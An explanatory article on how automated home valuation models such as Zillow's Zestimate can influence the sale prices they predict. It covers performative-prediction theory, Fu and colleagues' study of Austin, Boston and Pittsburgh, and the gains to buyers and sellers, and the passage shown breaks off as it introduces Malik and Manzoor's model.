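# When deployed models move the prices they predict: automated home valuation and algorithmic home buying

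## How models value homes, and how a prediction can change its own target

An automated valuation model (AVM) is software that estimates a property's market value from data on the property and on other sales. Local governments use AVMs to set property tax, lenders use them to check that a house is worth the loan against it, and some firms have used them to decide what to pay for houses they plan to resell. Most Americans know AVMs through the Zestimate, the estimate that the listings site Zillow publishes for most US homes (116 million, according to Zillow).

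Unlike a rain forecast, a home value estimate can affect what it predicts, because the people who settle the home's price can read it. An owner may look it up before choosing a list price (what the seller asks), and a buyer may look it up before bidding. The sale price (what the buyer pays) then partly reflects the estimate, and engineers later train and test the next version of the model on that sale price. This is a feedback loop, in which a prediction changes an outcome that becomes data for later predictions.

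### Why a home's value is hard to observe

Anyone can look up what a share in a large company is worth, because the company's shares are identical and trade all day. Homes differ in plot, condition and street, and any given home rarely sells. Redfin's *Only 28 Out of Every 1,000 U.S. Homes Changed Hands This Year* (2025) reports that 2.8% of US homes sold in the first nine months of 2025, the lowest rate in at least 30 years. Fortune (2025) explains that this rate is the number of homes sold divided by all existing homes that could sell. At that pace, the average home would sell about once in 27 years. Sales were still low a year later. *Existing home sales just hit their lowest level since 2010* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a market in which almost nobody is in foreclosure and owners are not selling.

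Between sales, a home's value is hypothetical. The *Standard on Automated Valuation Models* (2018) from the International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), the usual reference for property-tax assessors, defines fair market value as the amount that a well-informed buyer would be justified in paying, and a well-informed seller in accepting, in an open market where neither is under undue pressure. Nobody can look that amount up, so engineers instead use sale prices, which they can look up, both to fit a model and to test its accuracy.

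A home's sale price is a rough stand-in for its value. Sellers in a hurry accept less, and buyers competing for the same home pay more. In conference slides, the Cook County Assessor's Office (2024), which values property for taxation in and around Chicago, gave the example of a home that sells for 50% more than similar homes. It estimated that professional guidelines on which sales to disregard would remove about one sale in ten from the training data. Zillow excludes resales of foreclosed homes because it found that they sell at substantial discounts. Where sales are very scarce, the IAAO allows independent appraisals to serve as proxy sales, so one estimate of value becomes data for another even before a sale takes place.

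### From past sales to an estimate

Human appraisers still value homes the traditional way, by finding comparable sales (recent sales of similar nearby homes) and adjusting for the differences. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Real Estate Appraisal* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the field moved to automated valuation models (AVMs) because manual appraisals were expensive, slow and open to human bias.

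The simplest AVM is a regression, a formula that turns a home's features into a price. The IAAO divides building one into two stages. In *specification*, an analyst chooses the features and the form of the equation. In *calibration*, a statistical procedure finds the coefficients that best fit past sales. A simple formula might be $50,000, plus $120 for each square foot, plus $15,000 for each bathroom, which values a 1,500-square-foot home with two bathrooms at $260,000. Once calibrated, the formula can be used to value homes that have not sold.

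Later models replace the single equation with something more flexible. The Cook County Assessor's Office uses a method that adds up many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a property, and it has published a worked example with housing data from Ames, Iowa. In the example, the first tree places a house built in 1997, with 1,629 square feet of living area, in a group valued at $184,306. A second tree adds about $3,300, bringing the estimate to $187,627. The house had sold for $189,900. The office also uses the trees to answer the question owners ask most, which is what comparable sales lie behind their valuation. It rates two homes as more similar when more trees place them in the same group. With ten trees, the two closest matches each shared six groups with the target house. They had sold for $195,500 and $224,900, which shows how much the prices of "similar" homes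 can differ.

Zillow's current model is a neural network that uses county and tax records and data feeds from hundreds of multiple listing services, the local databases where agents post homes for sale. Other models also use photographs, advertisement text and maps of nearby amenities, according to Huang and colleagues.

Any valuation model becomes outdated as the market changes. The IAAO distinguishes between feeding new sale prices into an existing model, which it warns may reduce reliability, and recalibrating the model from scratch. Zillow does something like both. It refreshes its estimates several times a week and occasionally releases a rebuilt algorithm. Cook County updates more slowly, reassessing Chicago in one year and groups of suburbs in the next two, and the Cook County Assessor's Office shows residents how recent sales affected their home's assessment. In all these cases, recent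 sale prices feed back into the model, along with any influence the model had on them.

### How modellers report error

Analysts grade an AVM by comparing its estimates with actual sale prices. Huang and colleagues list the measures researchers use most: the mean absolute error (the average miss in dollars), the root mean square error (which gives large misses extra weight) and R² (the share of the variation in prices that the model accounts for). Companies tend to publish a median percentage error instead. If a model misses five sale prices by 2%, 3%, 6%, 8% and 30%, its median error is the middle value, 6%, and its average error is 9.8%. The median would still be 6% if the worst miss were 60%.

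Zillow's figures from July 2025 show how much the answer depends on when the model makes its estimate.

| Zestimates, all US states | Homes on the market | Homes off the market |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with an estimate | 1.9 million | 116.3 million |
| Median error | 1.83% | 7.01% |
| Within 5% of sale price | 84% | 39% |
| Within 10% of sale price | 95% | 63% |
| Within 20% of sale price | 99% | 83% |

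The gap arises because Zillow's model takes in the listing data once a home goes on the market, and a seller's asking price is a very good predictor of the sale price. The 1.83% therefore largely measures how well the model adjusts a number that a person has already supplied. The off-market figure is a better guide to how well the model does without an asking price, and it ranges from 4.27% in Las Vegas to 11.37% in Pittsburgh. Both error rates have fallen. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are Zillow's home price estimates accurate?* gives a median error of 13.6% for 2006, Zillow's first year, and of 8% when the article appeared.

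A median error also doesn't show whether a model's estimates tend to be too high or too low. A model that overvalues every home in a town by 6% gets the same score as one that is 6% too high on half of them and 6% too low on the rest, but only the first could push the whole town's prices in one direction. Assessors measure direction by dividing each home's estimate by its sale price. The typical ratio would be 1.06 for the first model and near 1 for the second.

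The IAAO recommends testing a model on sales that were not used to calibrate it. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training data, but it offers no protection if the buyers and sellers in the test sales saw the estimate before agreeing on a price. The *true error*, which is the gap between the estimate and the value the home would have had without the model, can then differ from the *measured error*, which is the gap between the estimate and the observed sale price. Only the measured error can be computed directly.

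### Three routes from estimate to price

A home-value estimate can influence a sale because owners and buyers can see it. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, follow a typical home through its sale. Before the home is listed, its page already shows a Zestimate, which the owner consults when setting a list price. Zillow's model uses that list price to revise the Zestimate, which appears just below the asking price on the listing page. Buyers see both numbers before they bid. After the sale, Zillow records the price and the model revises its estimates again, for this home and for those it treats as comparable. The estimate can therefore influence both the owner and the buyers in a single sale, and the model uses the list price and sale price that result. Zillow states that its estimates "are designed to track the market, not drive it",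 but whether they drive it depends on how owners and buyers use them.

Firms called iBuyers also trade on these estimates. They make quick cash offers for homes, priced largely by a model, and then resell the homes they buy. The estimate can therefore affect a sale price even if nobody finds it persuasive. If the seller accepts, the sale price is the model's estimate minus the firm's fees and margin, and it enters the public record as another comparable sale. If the seller refuses, no price enters the record, so the data include only the offers that sellers accepted.

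In mortgage lending, a valuation model affects whether a sale goes through more than it affects the price. After a buyer and seller agree on a price, the lender checks whether the home is worth that much. If an automated valuation model supports the stated value, the lender may get an appraisal waiver, which lets it make the mortgage without a human appraisal. If the valuation comes in low, the buyer has to find more cash, the parties have to renegotiate, or the sale falls through. So even when the model doesn't change the agreed price, it affects which agreed prices become recorded sales. Lenders seldom use Zillow's model for this, since most, according to Zillow, won't accept a Zestimate in place of an appraisal.

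### The theory of performative prediction

Economists worried about forecasts of this kind long before machine learning existed. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. He concluded that sound economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. But in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, as well as Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true after people react to it, provided that the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. On a square graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, an unbroken curve from the left side to the right side must meet the diagonal, where the forecast and the outcome are equal.

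The argument proves that a self-confirming forecast exists, but it gives no method for finding one. It also concerns a single number, whereas an AVM produces millions of estimates from one set of parameters. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to machine learning. It uses the term "performative prediction" for cases where deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts.

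They write θ for the model's parameters, such as the dollars per square foot in the toy regression above. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people act on the model with those parameters: here, the mix of homes and sale prices that the market produces once the estimates are public. A loss function ℓ(Z; θ) scores how badly the model does on a single observation Z, for instance by squaring the miss. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

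PR(θ) = the expected value of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary machine learning, the data distribution stays fixed as the engineer varies θ. Here θ appears in both the loss and the distribution, so a model can be "best" in two senses. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment generates, so that retraining on those data returns the same model.

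Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin. Each toss has a feature X, either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the bias the coin would have without the forecast's influence, ½ + θX is the forecast, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. Under squared loss, the stable choice of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = +1, the stable forecast is a 75% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the coin lands heads only about 77% of the time. The optimal forecast has a lower expected loss despite overstating the chance of heads, because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

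Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of predicting well *learning* and *steering*. A valuation company can reduce its error by fitting the market better, which is learning, or by influencing buyers and sellers to settle closer to its figures, which is steering. Steering can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

In practice companies retrain. The idealised version takes the data that the current model generated, finds the parameters that fit them best, deploys those and repeats. Whether this settles down depends on three quantities:

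- ε, the *sensitivity* of the data to the model. If the parameters change by some amount, the distribution of data moves by at most ε times that amount. The measure of movement is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one heap of probability into the other.
- β, the *smoothness* of the loss. It caps how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
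- γ, the *strong convexity* of the loss. It is a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upward on either side of its lowest point.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. A change in the parameters moves the data by at most ε times the size of the change, and that movement shifts the best-fitting parameters by at most β/γ times its own size. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, and because this factor is below one, each correction is smaller than the last.

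Retraining can fail if any one of these conditions is dropped. For example, suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. The retrained forecast then flips between 1 and 0 forever. Under the right conditions, a stable model is also fairly good, because its distance from an optimal model is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data. When people pay little attention to a model, ε is small and the stable and optimal models are nearly the same.

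Real AVMs fit the theorem only loosely. Engineers see a finite number of sales, not the full distribution D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues show that if each round has enough data and ε is below a stricter limit of γ/(2β), retraining still ends up close to the stable point. Neural networks such as Zillow's are harder to analyze because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits housing, because buyers react to the estimate they see and don't know the model's weights.

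Stability is also a weaker reason to trust a model than it sounds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces contain no evidence against it. An engineer can test for stability by collecting current data and checking whether a newly fitted model does any better on them. No such test exists for optimality, because current data show little about how the market would have behaved under a different model.

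### A loop with one home and one number

The smallest possible version of the loop has one home with a fixed value, one estimate and one price. Let α stand for *reliance*, the share of a change in the model's estimate that passes into the price people agree on:

price = (1 − α) × value + α × estimate

next estimate = price

Suppose the home would sell for $400,000 without the model, and the model values it at $480,000, which is 20% too high. If α is 0.15, the parties settle on $412,000, which becomes the next estimate and is only 3% too high. If α is 0.8, they settle on $464,000, and the next estimate is still 16% too high. Subtracting the value from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the true error by α.

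| True error of the estimate | α = 0.15 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% |
| After 1 round | 3% | 16% |
| After 2 rounds | 0.45% | 12.8% |
| After 5 rounds | under 0.01% | 6.6% |
| After 10 rounds | practically zero | 2.1% |

The error falls below 1% after two rounds when reliance is low and after fourteen when it is high. If α is exactly 1, people pay whatever the estimate is, so every estimate comes true and the error never shrinks. If α is above 1, the error grows. That would require buyers to overreact, for example by reading a high estimate as a sign of a boom.

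This is a simple case of the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues. The price moves by α for every dollar that the estimate moves, so ε equals α. For squared loss, β equals γ, so the convergence condition ε < γ/β becomes α < 1. Unlike the coin example, this one has no randomness in its prices, so the stable estimate and the optimal estimate both equal the home's value.

It leaves out a good deal. The same home does not sell again next month, so in reality an error has to travel through comparable sales of other homes. Fu and colleagues note that averaging over many homes weakens the loop further, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. They also found that each effect they measured along the way was smaller than one-for-one. But errors cancel this way only if they are independent of each other. If a model's estimates lag a falling market, they will be too high for every home in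 the area, and averaging them will not remove the error.

The toy model also goes from estimate to price in a single step. In a real sale, the estimate may influence the list price, which the valuation model then uses as an input. When it does, in the theory's terms, the model has changed its own inputs as well as its target. The equation also treats reliance on the estimate as a single constant, though a first-time buyer and a local investor are unlikely to give a website the same weight. Finally, every round of the toy model ends in a sale, whereas some real deals fall through and are missing from the data.

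Finally, the example holds the home's value fixed at $400,000, while real values move with interest rates, jobs and the seasons. Changes in the data that would have happened even if no one had deployed the model are called *drift*. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, the basic theory sets drift aside and assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of when it is used or what came before it. Sales records reflect both drift and the model's own influence, and separating the two is a research problem. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) takes up this problem for streams of data. We could fill in the table above easily only because the home's value was given. An analyst at a real company has the estimates and the sale prices but not the value, and strong reliance on the estimates pulls sale prices and estimates together whether or not the estimates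 were right.

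## Zillow's published estimates and what homes then sell for

A new kitchen can raise a home's estimate, list price and sale price together, even if nobody involved in the sale looks at Zillow. So to measure how much people rely on published estimates, a researcher needs estimates that changed for reasons unrelated to the homes. Zillow says in *What is a Zestimate?* that the estimate "does not set or influence a home's list price".

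Fu and colleagues tested this using Zillow's updates to its algorithm, which changed millions of estimates overnight while the homes stayed the same. They found that owners respond strongly to the estimate and that buyers respond weakly once they know the asking price. The strength of the whole loop also depends on how much the list price affects the sale price, which they did not measure.

### Recording what owners and buyers saw

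From March 2019 to March 2021, Fu and colleagues copied the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks. This gave them about 60 snapshots of nearly every home in the three cities. They needed snapshots because Zillow's website does not preserve the estimates it once displayed. Each home's page charts past Zestimates, but Zillow recalculates them from old data with its current algorithm, so the charted value for a given month may differ from the one displayed that month. Earlier studies had largely relied on these charts.

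The charts were still useful for detecting algorithm updates. Old data don't change, so a home's chart should look the same from one visit to the next. In April and October 2019, the charts shifted for most homes, so Zillow had installed a new algorithm each time. Zillow announced another update in June 2019, but the charts did not shift then.

An update changes how the algorithm converts a home's features into dollars. Suppose the old version adds $10,000 for a fireplace and the new one adds $14,000. An owner who lists a house with a fireplace just after the update sees an estimate $4,000 higher than the owner of an identical house who listed just before. If owners with fireplaces then start asking for more relative to owners without them, the estimate is the likely reason.

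Economists call a source of variation like this an *instrument*. Fu and colleagues used it in two stages. They first predicted each home's Zestimate from many features, such as bedrooms, roof type and flooring, and let the weight on every feature change after each update. The predicted Zestimate therefore moves with the updates but does not reflect a renovation that only the owner knows about. They then related list prices to the predicted Zestimates, controlling for the same features, the neighbourhood, and the date in each city.

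The method assumes that buyers and sellers did not change how they value home features in the same way and at the same time as the algorithm did. This is plausible because tastes usually shift gradually and an update is sudden. But Zillow updates its algorithm to match the market better, so if fireplaces had been gaining value all year, a new version might be catching up with a change that owners had already noticed. Fu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only homes listed within about a month of an update, so tastes had little time to change.

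### Strong effects on list prices, weak effects on buyers

| Effect of a 1% higher Zestimate | All of 2019 | Within about a month of an update |
|---|---|---|
| On the list price | 0.733% (17,364 homes) | 0.579% (10,492 homes) |
| On the sale price, if the list price stays the same | 0.081% (1,059 sales) | 0.097% (556 sales) |

If the Zestimate for a $400,000 home is 5% too high, the 2019 figures imply that the owner will ask for about $14,700 more. A buyer who sees the same asking price next to a Zestimate that is 5% higher will pay only about $1,600 more.

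The effect on list prices is well supported. It is similar for houses and condominiums, and it remains large in the narrower window, where the key assumption is safest, though it drops by about a fifth. An ordinary regression without the instrument gives a smaller estimate, 0.639%, so hidden differences between homes seem to have made reliance look weaker than it was. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because owners often fix up a home before selling it. Zillow doesn't yet know about the work, so the home has a low Zestimate and a high list price.

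A dissertation, *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market*, found the same behaviour among sellers. Owners whose Zestimates were too high asked inflated prices, then cut them by 2% and took three days longer to sell on average. They still got more than owners of similar homes whose Zestimates were too low. They were also more likely to withdraw their homes without selling, so some of the most overpriced homes had no sale price.

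There is less evidence on buyers. Texas does not require the disclosure of sale prices, so Fu and colleagues could use only Boston and Pittsburgh. They also needed the Zestimate that buyers saw before any offers could have affected it, so they kept only homes whose pages they had copied within three days of listing. This left 1,059 sales out of about 15,000. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from almost zero to about 0.16%.

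The result also depends on the June update. Without it, the estimated effect falls to 0.054% and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Relying on that update is awkward because it did more than change the weights on bedrooms and floor area. According to Zillow's June 2019 announcement, *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm*, it was also the first version to analyse photographs of a home and to use the list price directly.

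### How the list price entered the Zestimate

Two years earlier, Zillow had argued against using list prices this way. Zillow's *Home Value Estimates* compared the company's estimates with those of its rival Redfin for homes in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle.

| Median error, King County, 2017 | Before listing | After listing |
|---|---|---|
| Zillow | 7.8% | 4.1% |
| Redfin | 9.1% | 2.7% |
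| The list price itself | – | 3.6% |

Zillow's estimates were more accurate than Redfin's until the homes went on the market. Redfin's estimates then became more accurate because the company based them directly on list prices. The list price alone would have been a more accurate estimate than Zillow's.

Zillow replied that this kind of accuracy was of little use to buyers, who already know the asking price and want a second opinion. It pointed to a home in South Carolina that an agent had accidentally listed for $129,900,000 instead of $129,900. Redfin's estimate rose above $130 million, while the Zestimate stayed around $120,000. The home sold for $130,000.

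Even then, list prices had some effect on Zillow's estimates. Its system produced several estimates for each home using different methods. If the one it would otherwise have published was far from the list price, the system looked for a closer one. In Zillow's example, the candidates are $40,000, $50,000 and $100,000. The system would normally publish something near $50,000, but if the owner lists the home at $95,000, it publishes $100,000.

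Inman's *What's The Deal With Zillow Changing Its Zestimates?* (2018) describes a home in Carmichael, California, with a list price of $380,000 and a Zestimate of $380,414. When a buyer agreed to pay $335,000, the Zestimate quickly dropped to $346,364. A Zillow spokeswoman told Inman that the company adjusted an estimate when it thought the listing agent had information Zillow lacked. In other cases, Zillow moved the estimate further down the page or added a warning that it might be missing something.

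In its June 2019 update, Zillow adopted the approach it had criticised, using list price, listing description and days on the market as direct inputs to its estimates. It reported that the median error for homes on the market had fallen below 2%.

The averages that Fu and colleagues report show how far the Zestimate moves once an owner names a price.

| Average | Austin | Boston | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
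| Zestimate before listing | $507,000 | $782,000 | $223,000 |
| List price | $562,000 | $831,000 | $253,000 |
| Zestimate after listing | $543,000 | $827,000 | $249,000 |
| Share of the gap closed | 65% | 92% | 85% |

The shares in the last row are approximate because some homes lack a Zestimate after listing. The list price causes only part of the jump, because a new listing often also corrects the floor area or mentions a renovation.

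To isolate the effect of the list price, Fu and colleagues compared homes whose Zillow pages they had copied one day before listing with homes whose pages they had copied one day after. Before listing, when the list price was not yet available to Zillow, a 1% higher list price went with a 0.539% higher Zestimate. One day after listing, it went with a 0.565% higher Zestimate. The difference suggests that Zillow's algorithm does respond to the list price, but most of the relationship existed before listing because owners and the algorithm used much of the same information.

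As of November 8, 2026, Zillow reports a median error of 1.80% for homes on the market and 7.21% for homes off it. In the study's three cities, the error for homes on the market is 1.84% in Austin, 2.27% in Boston and 2.21% in Pittsburgh. Zillow calculates these figures from the last Zestimate it showed before the home went *pending*, meaning the seller had accepted an offer. By then the algorithm has both the list price and the number of days the home has gone without a buyer.

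Since July 2025, the on-market error has improved slightly from 1.83%, while the off-market error has worsened from 7.01%. An overseer who looked only at the on-market figure would not see that Zillow had become worse at valuing homes without an owner's help.

### A simulated error in every estimate

Fu and colleagues simulated an error shared by a whole city, using 10,000 comparable homes. Without a Zestimate, each home would list at 102 and sell for 100. Each week, every home has a 0.05% chance of going on the market. The Zestimate of a home that isn't for sale is the average of the previous week's sale prices and list prices, with the list prices first multiplied by 100/102.

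For the first 20 weeks, all the estimates are correct and prices stay constant. In week 21, Fu and colleagues add a random error, with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, to every Zestimate. They then run the market for another 80 weeks, and repeat the simulation 10,000 times.

List prices and sale prices both jump, but list prices jump much more. Both then drop quickly and return to normal after about 60 weeks. The error shrinks at each step, as in the one-home loop of the previous section. When Fu and colleagues added errors that averaged zero instead of 20, average prices hardly changed.

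In one variation, they put a 20% error in one week's sale prices instead of in the Zestimates, and it disappeared after about 20 weeks. In the other, they hid any Zestimate more than 20 away from the list price, as Zillow sometimes does, and prices returned to normal sooner. They add that the real algorithm probably uses several months of sales, which would dilute one bad week. But using a longer period would also keep that week in the data for longer.

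Sixty weeks is a long time for the kind of disturbance that Fu and colleagues describe as short-lived. Part of the delay probably comes from how they model selling. A home listed at 102 has a 5.5% chance of selling each week, so it takes 18 weeks to sell on average. A home listed at 117 after the error has only about a 2% chance each week, so it takes 48 weeks on average.

### The missing effect of list prices on sale prices

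The appendix to the study gives the formulas for what happens to a home once its owner decides to sell:

list price = 102 + 0.733 × (Zestimate − 100)

revised Zestimate = Zestimate + 0.565 × (list price − 102)

sale price = 100 + 0.081 × (revised Zestimate − 100)

If the Zestimate is 120, the list price comes to 116.7, the revised Zestimate to 128.3 and the sale price to 102.3.

The third formula does not contain the list price. The figure of 0.081 is the effect of a higher Zestimate on buyers who face the *same* list price, but in the simulation the list price has just gone up by almost 15. The simulated sale price does not respond to that increase and ends up 12% below the list price. Real buyers sometimes negotiate a discount that large from an optimistic owner, but in Zillow's King County data the typical gap between list price and sale price was 3.6%.

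The omission makes the loop look weaker than it is if a higher list price leads to a higher sale price. In the simulation, a Zestimate that is 1% higher raises the list price by 0.733% and the revised Zestimate by 1.41%, so the sale price rises by 0.081 × 1.41, or about 0.11%. The 0.081 comes from a regression that also has a coefficient of 0.939 for the list price. Including that coefficient would add 0.939 × 0.733, or 0.69%, for a total of about 0.80%. Reliance, the α of the previous section, would then be about 0.8 instead of 0.11.

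But 0.939 is not a causal estimate, because Fu and colleagues used an instrument only for the Zestimate. They note that measuring the effect of the list price would have required a second instrument. An owner with a new roof asks for more and gets more, but would have got much of the extra money even with a lower asking price, and the coefficient includes all such cases. The table below shows how reliance depends on the true effect of list prices. The last column uses the one-home loop from the previous section.

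| If a 1% higher list price raises the sale price by | Reliance (α) | Rounds until a 20% error is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (as in the simulation) | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.25% | 0.30 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 0.48 | 5 |
| 0.939% (the regression coefficient) | 0.80 | 14 |

*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) provides some evidence for the low end, finding that sale prices move by about 15% of the error in a Zestimate. The estimate does not hold list prices fixed, so it should include their effect on sale prices.

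The omission matters less for the simulated market as a whole than for one home. The Zestimates of homes that are not for sale depend on both list prices and sale prices, and list prices already carry forward about 72% of the error. If the two kinds of price counted equally, each round would pass on about 42% of the error without the omitted effect and 76% with it. The error shrinks toward zero in both cases, so the main conclusion of Fu and colleagues still holds, but how fast it shrinks is much less certain than the simulation suggests.

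The second formula errs in the opposite direction. It raises the Zestimate from 120 to 128 because the owner asked for 117, when a real Zestimate that moved toward the list price would fall. The formula's 0.565 is also the correlation described earlier, most of which existed before Zillow knew the list price. These problems make little difference because buyers react so weakly to the Zestimate. Leaving out the revision entirely would lower the simulated sale price by only 0.7.

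The size of the missing effect also determines how to read Zillow's small error figures. Suppose a home would sell for $400,000 without the model, and its Zestimate before listing is $440,000. The owner lists high, and the Zestimate settles at $435,000. If reliance is 0.8, the home sells for $432,000. The measured error is 0.7%, while the true error, measured against $400,000, is almost 9%. If reliance is 0.11, the home sells for about $404,500, and the measured error is 7.5%, close to the true one. A regulator would want to know about the mistake in both cases, but the published accuracy figures reveal it only when people rely on the Zestimate very little.

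### The pandemic as a test

Fu and colleagues also looked for errors that fade over time in real prices. They used the US declaration of a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13, 2020 as a temporary shock that pushed prices up in some neighbourhoods and down in others. Some owners had listed their homes in the four weeks before the declaration and found a buyer only after it. Their list prices predated the emergency, so the ratio of sale price to list price shows how buyers in each zip code reacted to it.

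They adjusted this ratio for home features and zip code, then subtracted the same measure for 2019 to remove lasting changes, such as a new preference for larger homes in less crowded places. They compared zip codes where the remainder was above 0.01 with those where it was below −0.01, leaving out the homes used to measure the shock. The table shows how much higher Zestimates and prices were in the zip codes with a positive shock. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

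| Listed in 2020 | Zestimate before listing | List price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April (after the declaration) | 5.6% | 1.6% | −1.5% |
| May–June | 4.8%* | 4.3%* | 4.7%* |
| July–August | 4.5% | 4.9%* | 2.7% |
| September–October | 2.1% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| November–December | 4.0% | 2.3% | −2.7% |

The gap in sale prices opened in May and June and was gone by the end of the year. Its closing is good evidence against a loop that makes errors grow, at least for shocks of a few percent. The evidence that Zestimates recovered is weaker. The gap in Zestimates was still 4.0% at the end of the year, not much smaller than in the summer, and it was no longer statistically significant mainly because the estimate had become less precise.

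The test also concerns a different kind of error from the one in the simulation. *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (2024) points out that the pandemic came from outside the loop between people and the algorithm. Buyers in some places panicked and then calmed down, and prices would have recovered with or without a Zestimate. Finding out whether the Zestimate slowed the recovery would require similar neighbourhoods without Zestimates, and there are hardly any.

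Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only three cities for two years, had no inside knowledge of the algorithm, and took as given which homes went on the market. If a high Zestimate encourages people to sell, it also affects which homes end up in the data, and their estimates don't capture this.

### Who relies on the Zestimate, and who gains from it

Reliance on Zestimates also varies from sale to sale. Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 homes sold in and around Philadelphia between May 2017 and May 2019. Sale prices there also responded when Zestimates changed for reasons unrelated to the home. All of these sales came before Zillow made the list price a direct input to the Zestimate, so they support the less certain half of the results from Boston and Pittsburgh.

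A buyer and a seller each have private opinions about a home, and according to Yu, the Zestimate helps them agree by giving them a number they can both see. Yu found that they rely on it more when their private information makes agreement harder. Reliance is therefore probably highest for unusual homes and in places with few recent sales, where a valuation model also has the least data to work with. Yu also suggests that the Zestimate might reduce racial disparities in home prices by giving people less biased information than they would otherwise use.

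People can be better off relying on an estimate even when it is imperfect. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (2025), by Runshan Fu and four co-authors, examines this using data on 4,027 homes listed in 140 Pittsburgh neighbourhoods between February and October 2019. They built a model of how buyers and sellers behave when they are unsure what a home is worth, fitted it to the data, and used it to work out what the Zestimate had changed.

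According to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), the Zestimate on average raised sellers' profits by 4.36% and buyers' surplus (what a home is worth to its buyer minus the price paid) by 5.94%. NYU Stern reports the same averages. Miller's Carnegie Mellon University summary, *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market*, gives slightly lower ones, 4.2% and 5.4%.

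Buyers and sellers can both gain because better information makes sellers more patient. An owner who doesn't know whether her home is worth $280,000 or $320,000 may accept an offer of $290,000, for fear that the home is worth only $280,000 and nobody will offer more. If she sees a Zestimate of $315,000, she is more likely to set a higher *reservation price* (the lowest offer she would accept) and wait. When a buyer eventually meets her price, she earns more, and the home tends to go to someone who values it more than the first bidder did.

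The gains were largest in poor neighbourhoods, even though the Zestimate is less accurate there. INFORMS reports that sellers' profits rose by 4.78% and buyers' surplus by 9.09% in poor neighbourhoods, compared with 4.21% and 7.26% in rich ones. In Miller's figures, neighbourhoods in the middle gained least. *Unequal Impact* attributes the larger gains in poor neighbourhoods to the greater uncertainty that people there start with.

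A less accurate Zestimate can be more useful to an owner whose own guess is also less accurate. Suppose that an owner in a rich neighbourhood can guess her home's value with a standard error of $20,000, that the Zestimate has a standard error of $15,000, and that the two errors are independent. The best weighted average of the two puts 64% of the weight on the Zestimate and has a standard error of $12,000, which is $8,000 lower than that of her guess alone. If the standard errors in a poor neighbourhood are $40,000 for the owner and $20,000 for the Zestimate, and are again independent, the best average puts 80% of the weight on the Zestimate and has a standard error of about $18,000, an improvement of $22,000.

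INFORMS reports that only 44% of homes with Zestimates that were too low still brought their sellers a higher profit, while 73% of buyers of homes with Zestimates that were too high still gained. Miller notes that the model leaves out bidding wars and that its buyers consider one home at a time.

More important for the feedback loop, the model treats the Zestimate as an unbiased signal of a home's value, with errors as likely to be too high as too low. As described, the model also includes no retraining on the resulting sale prices, so the gains apply to a market where the Zestimate influences prices but isn't updated from them. With retraining, the people who gain most from accurate Zestimates would also be the most exposed to errors in them. If Zestimates were 10% too low across a poor neighbourhood, owners there would have good reason to trust them more than owners elsewhere would, and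 their sale prices would pass more of the error on to the next version.

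## Theoretical models in which the loop hides or builds up error

In the simulation by Fu and colleagues, people give the Zestimate the same weight however accurate it appears. Nikhil Malik and Emaad Manzoor drop this assumption in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*. In their theory, people rely more on an estimate that looks accurate, and this reliance makes it look even more accurate. At the extreme, every home sells for exactly its estimate, so the measured error is zero no matter how wrong the estimates are.

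Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology have proposed a different theory, in which overestimates and underestimates both drive prices up. The assumptions of both theories can be partly checked against data from Zillow.

### How reliance hides an error

Malik and Manzoor define a home's true value as the average price it would fetch if it could be sold thousands of times in a market without a valuation model. A seller starts with her own valuation, which is right on average but noisy. She then mixes in the published estimate:

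valuation = (1 − α) × own valuation + α × estimate

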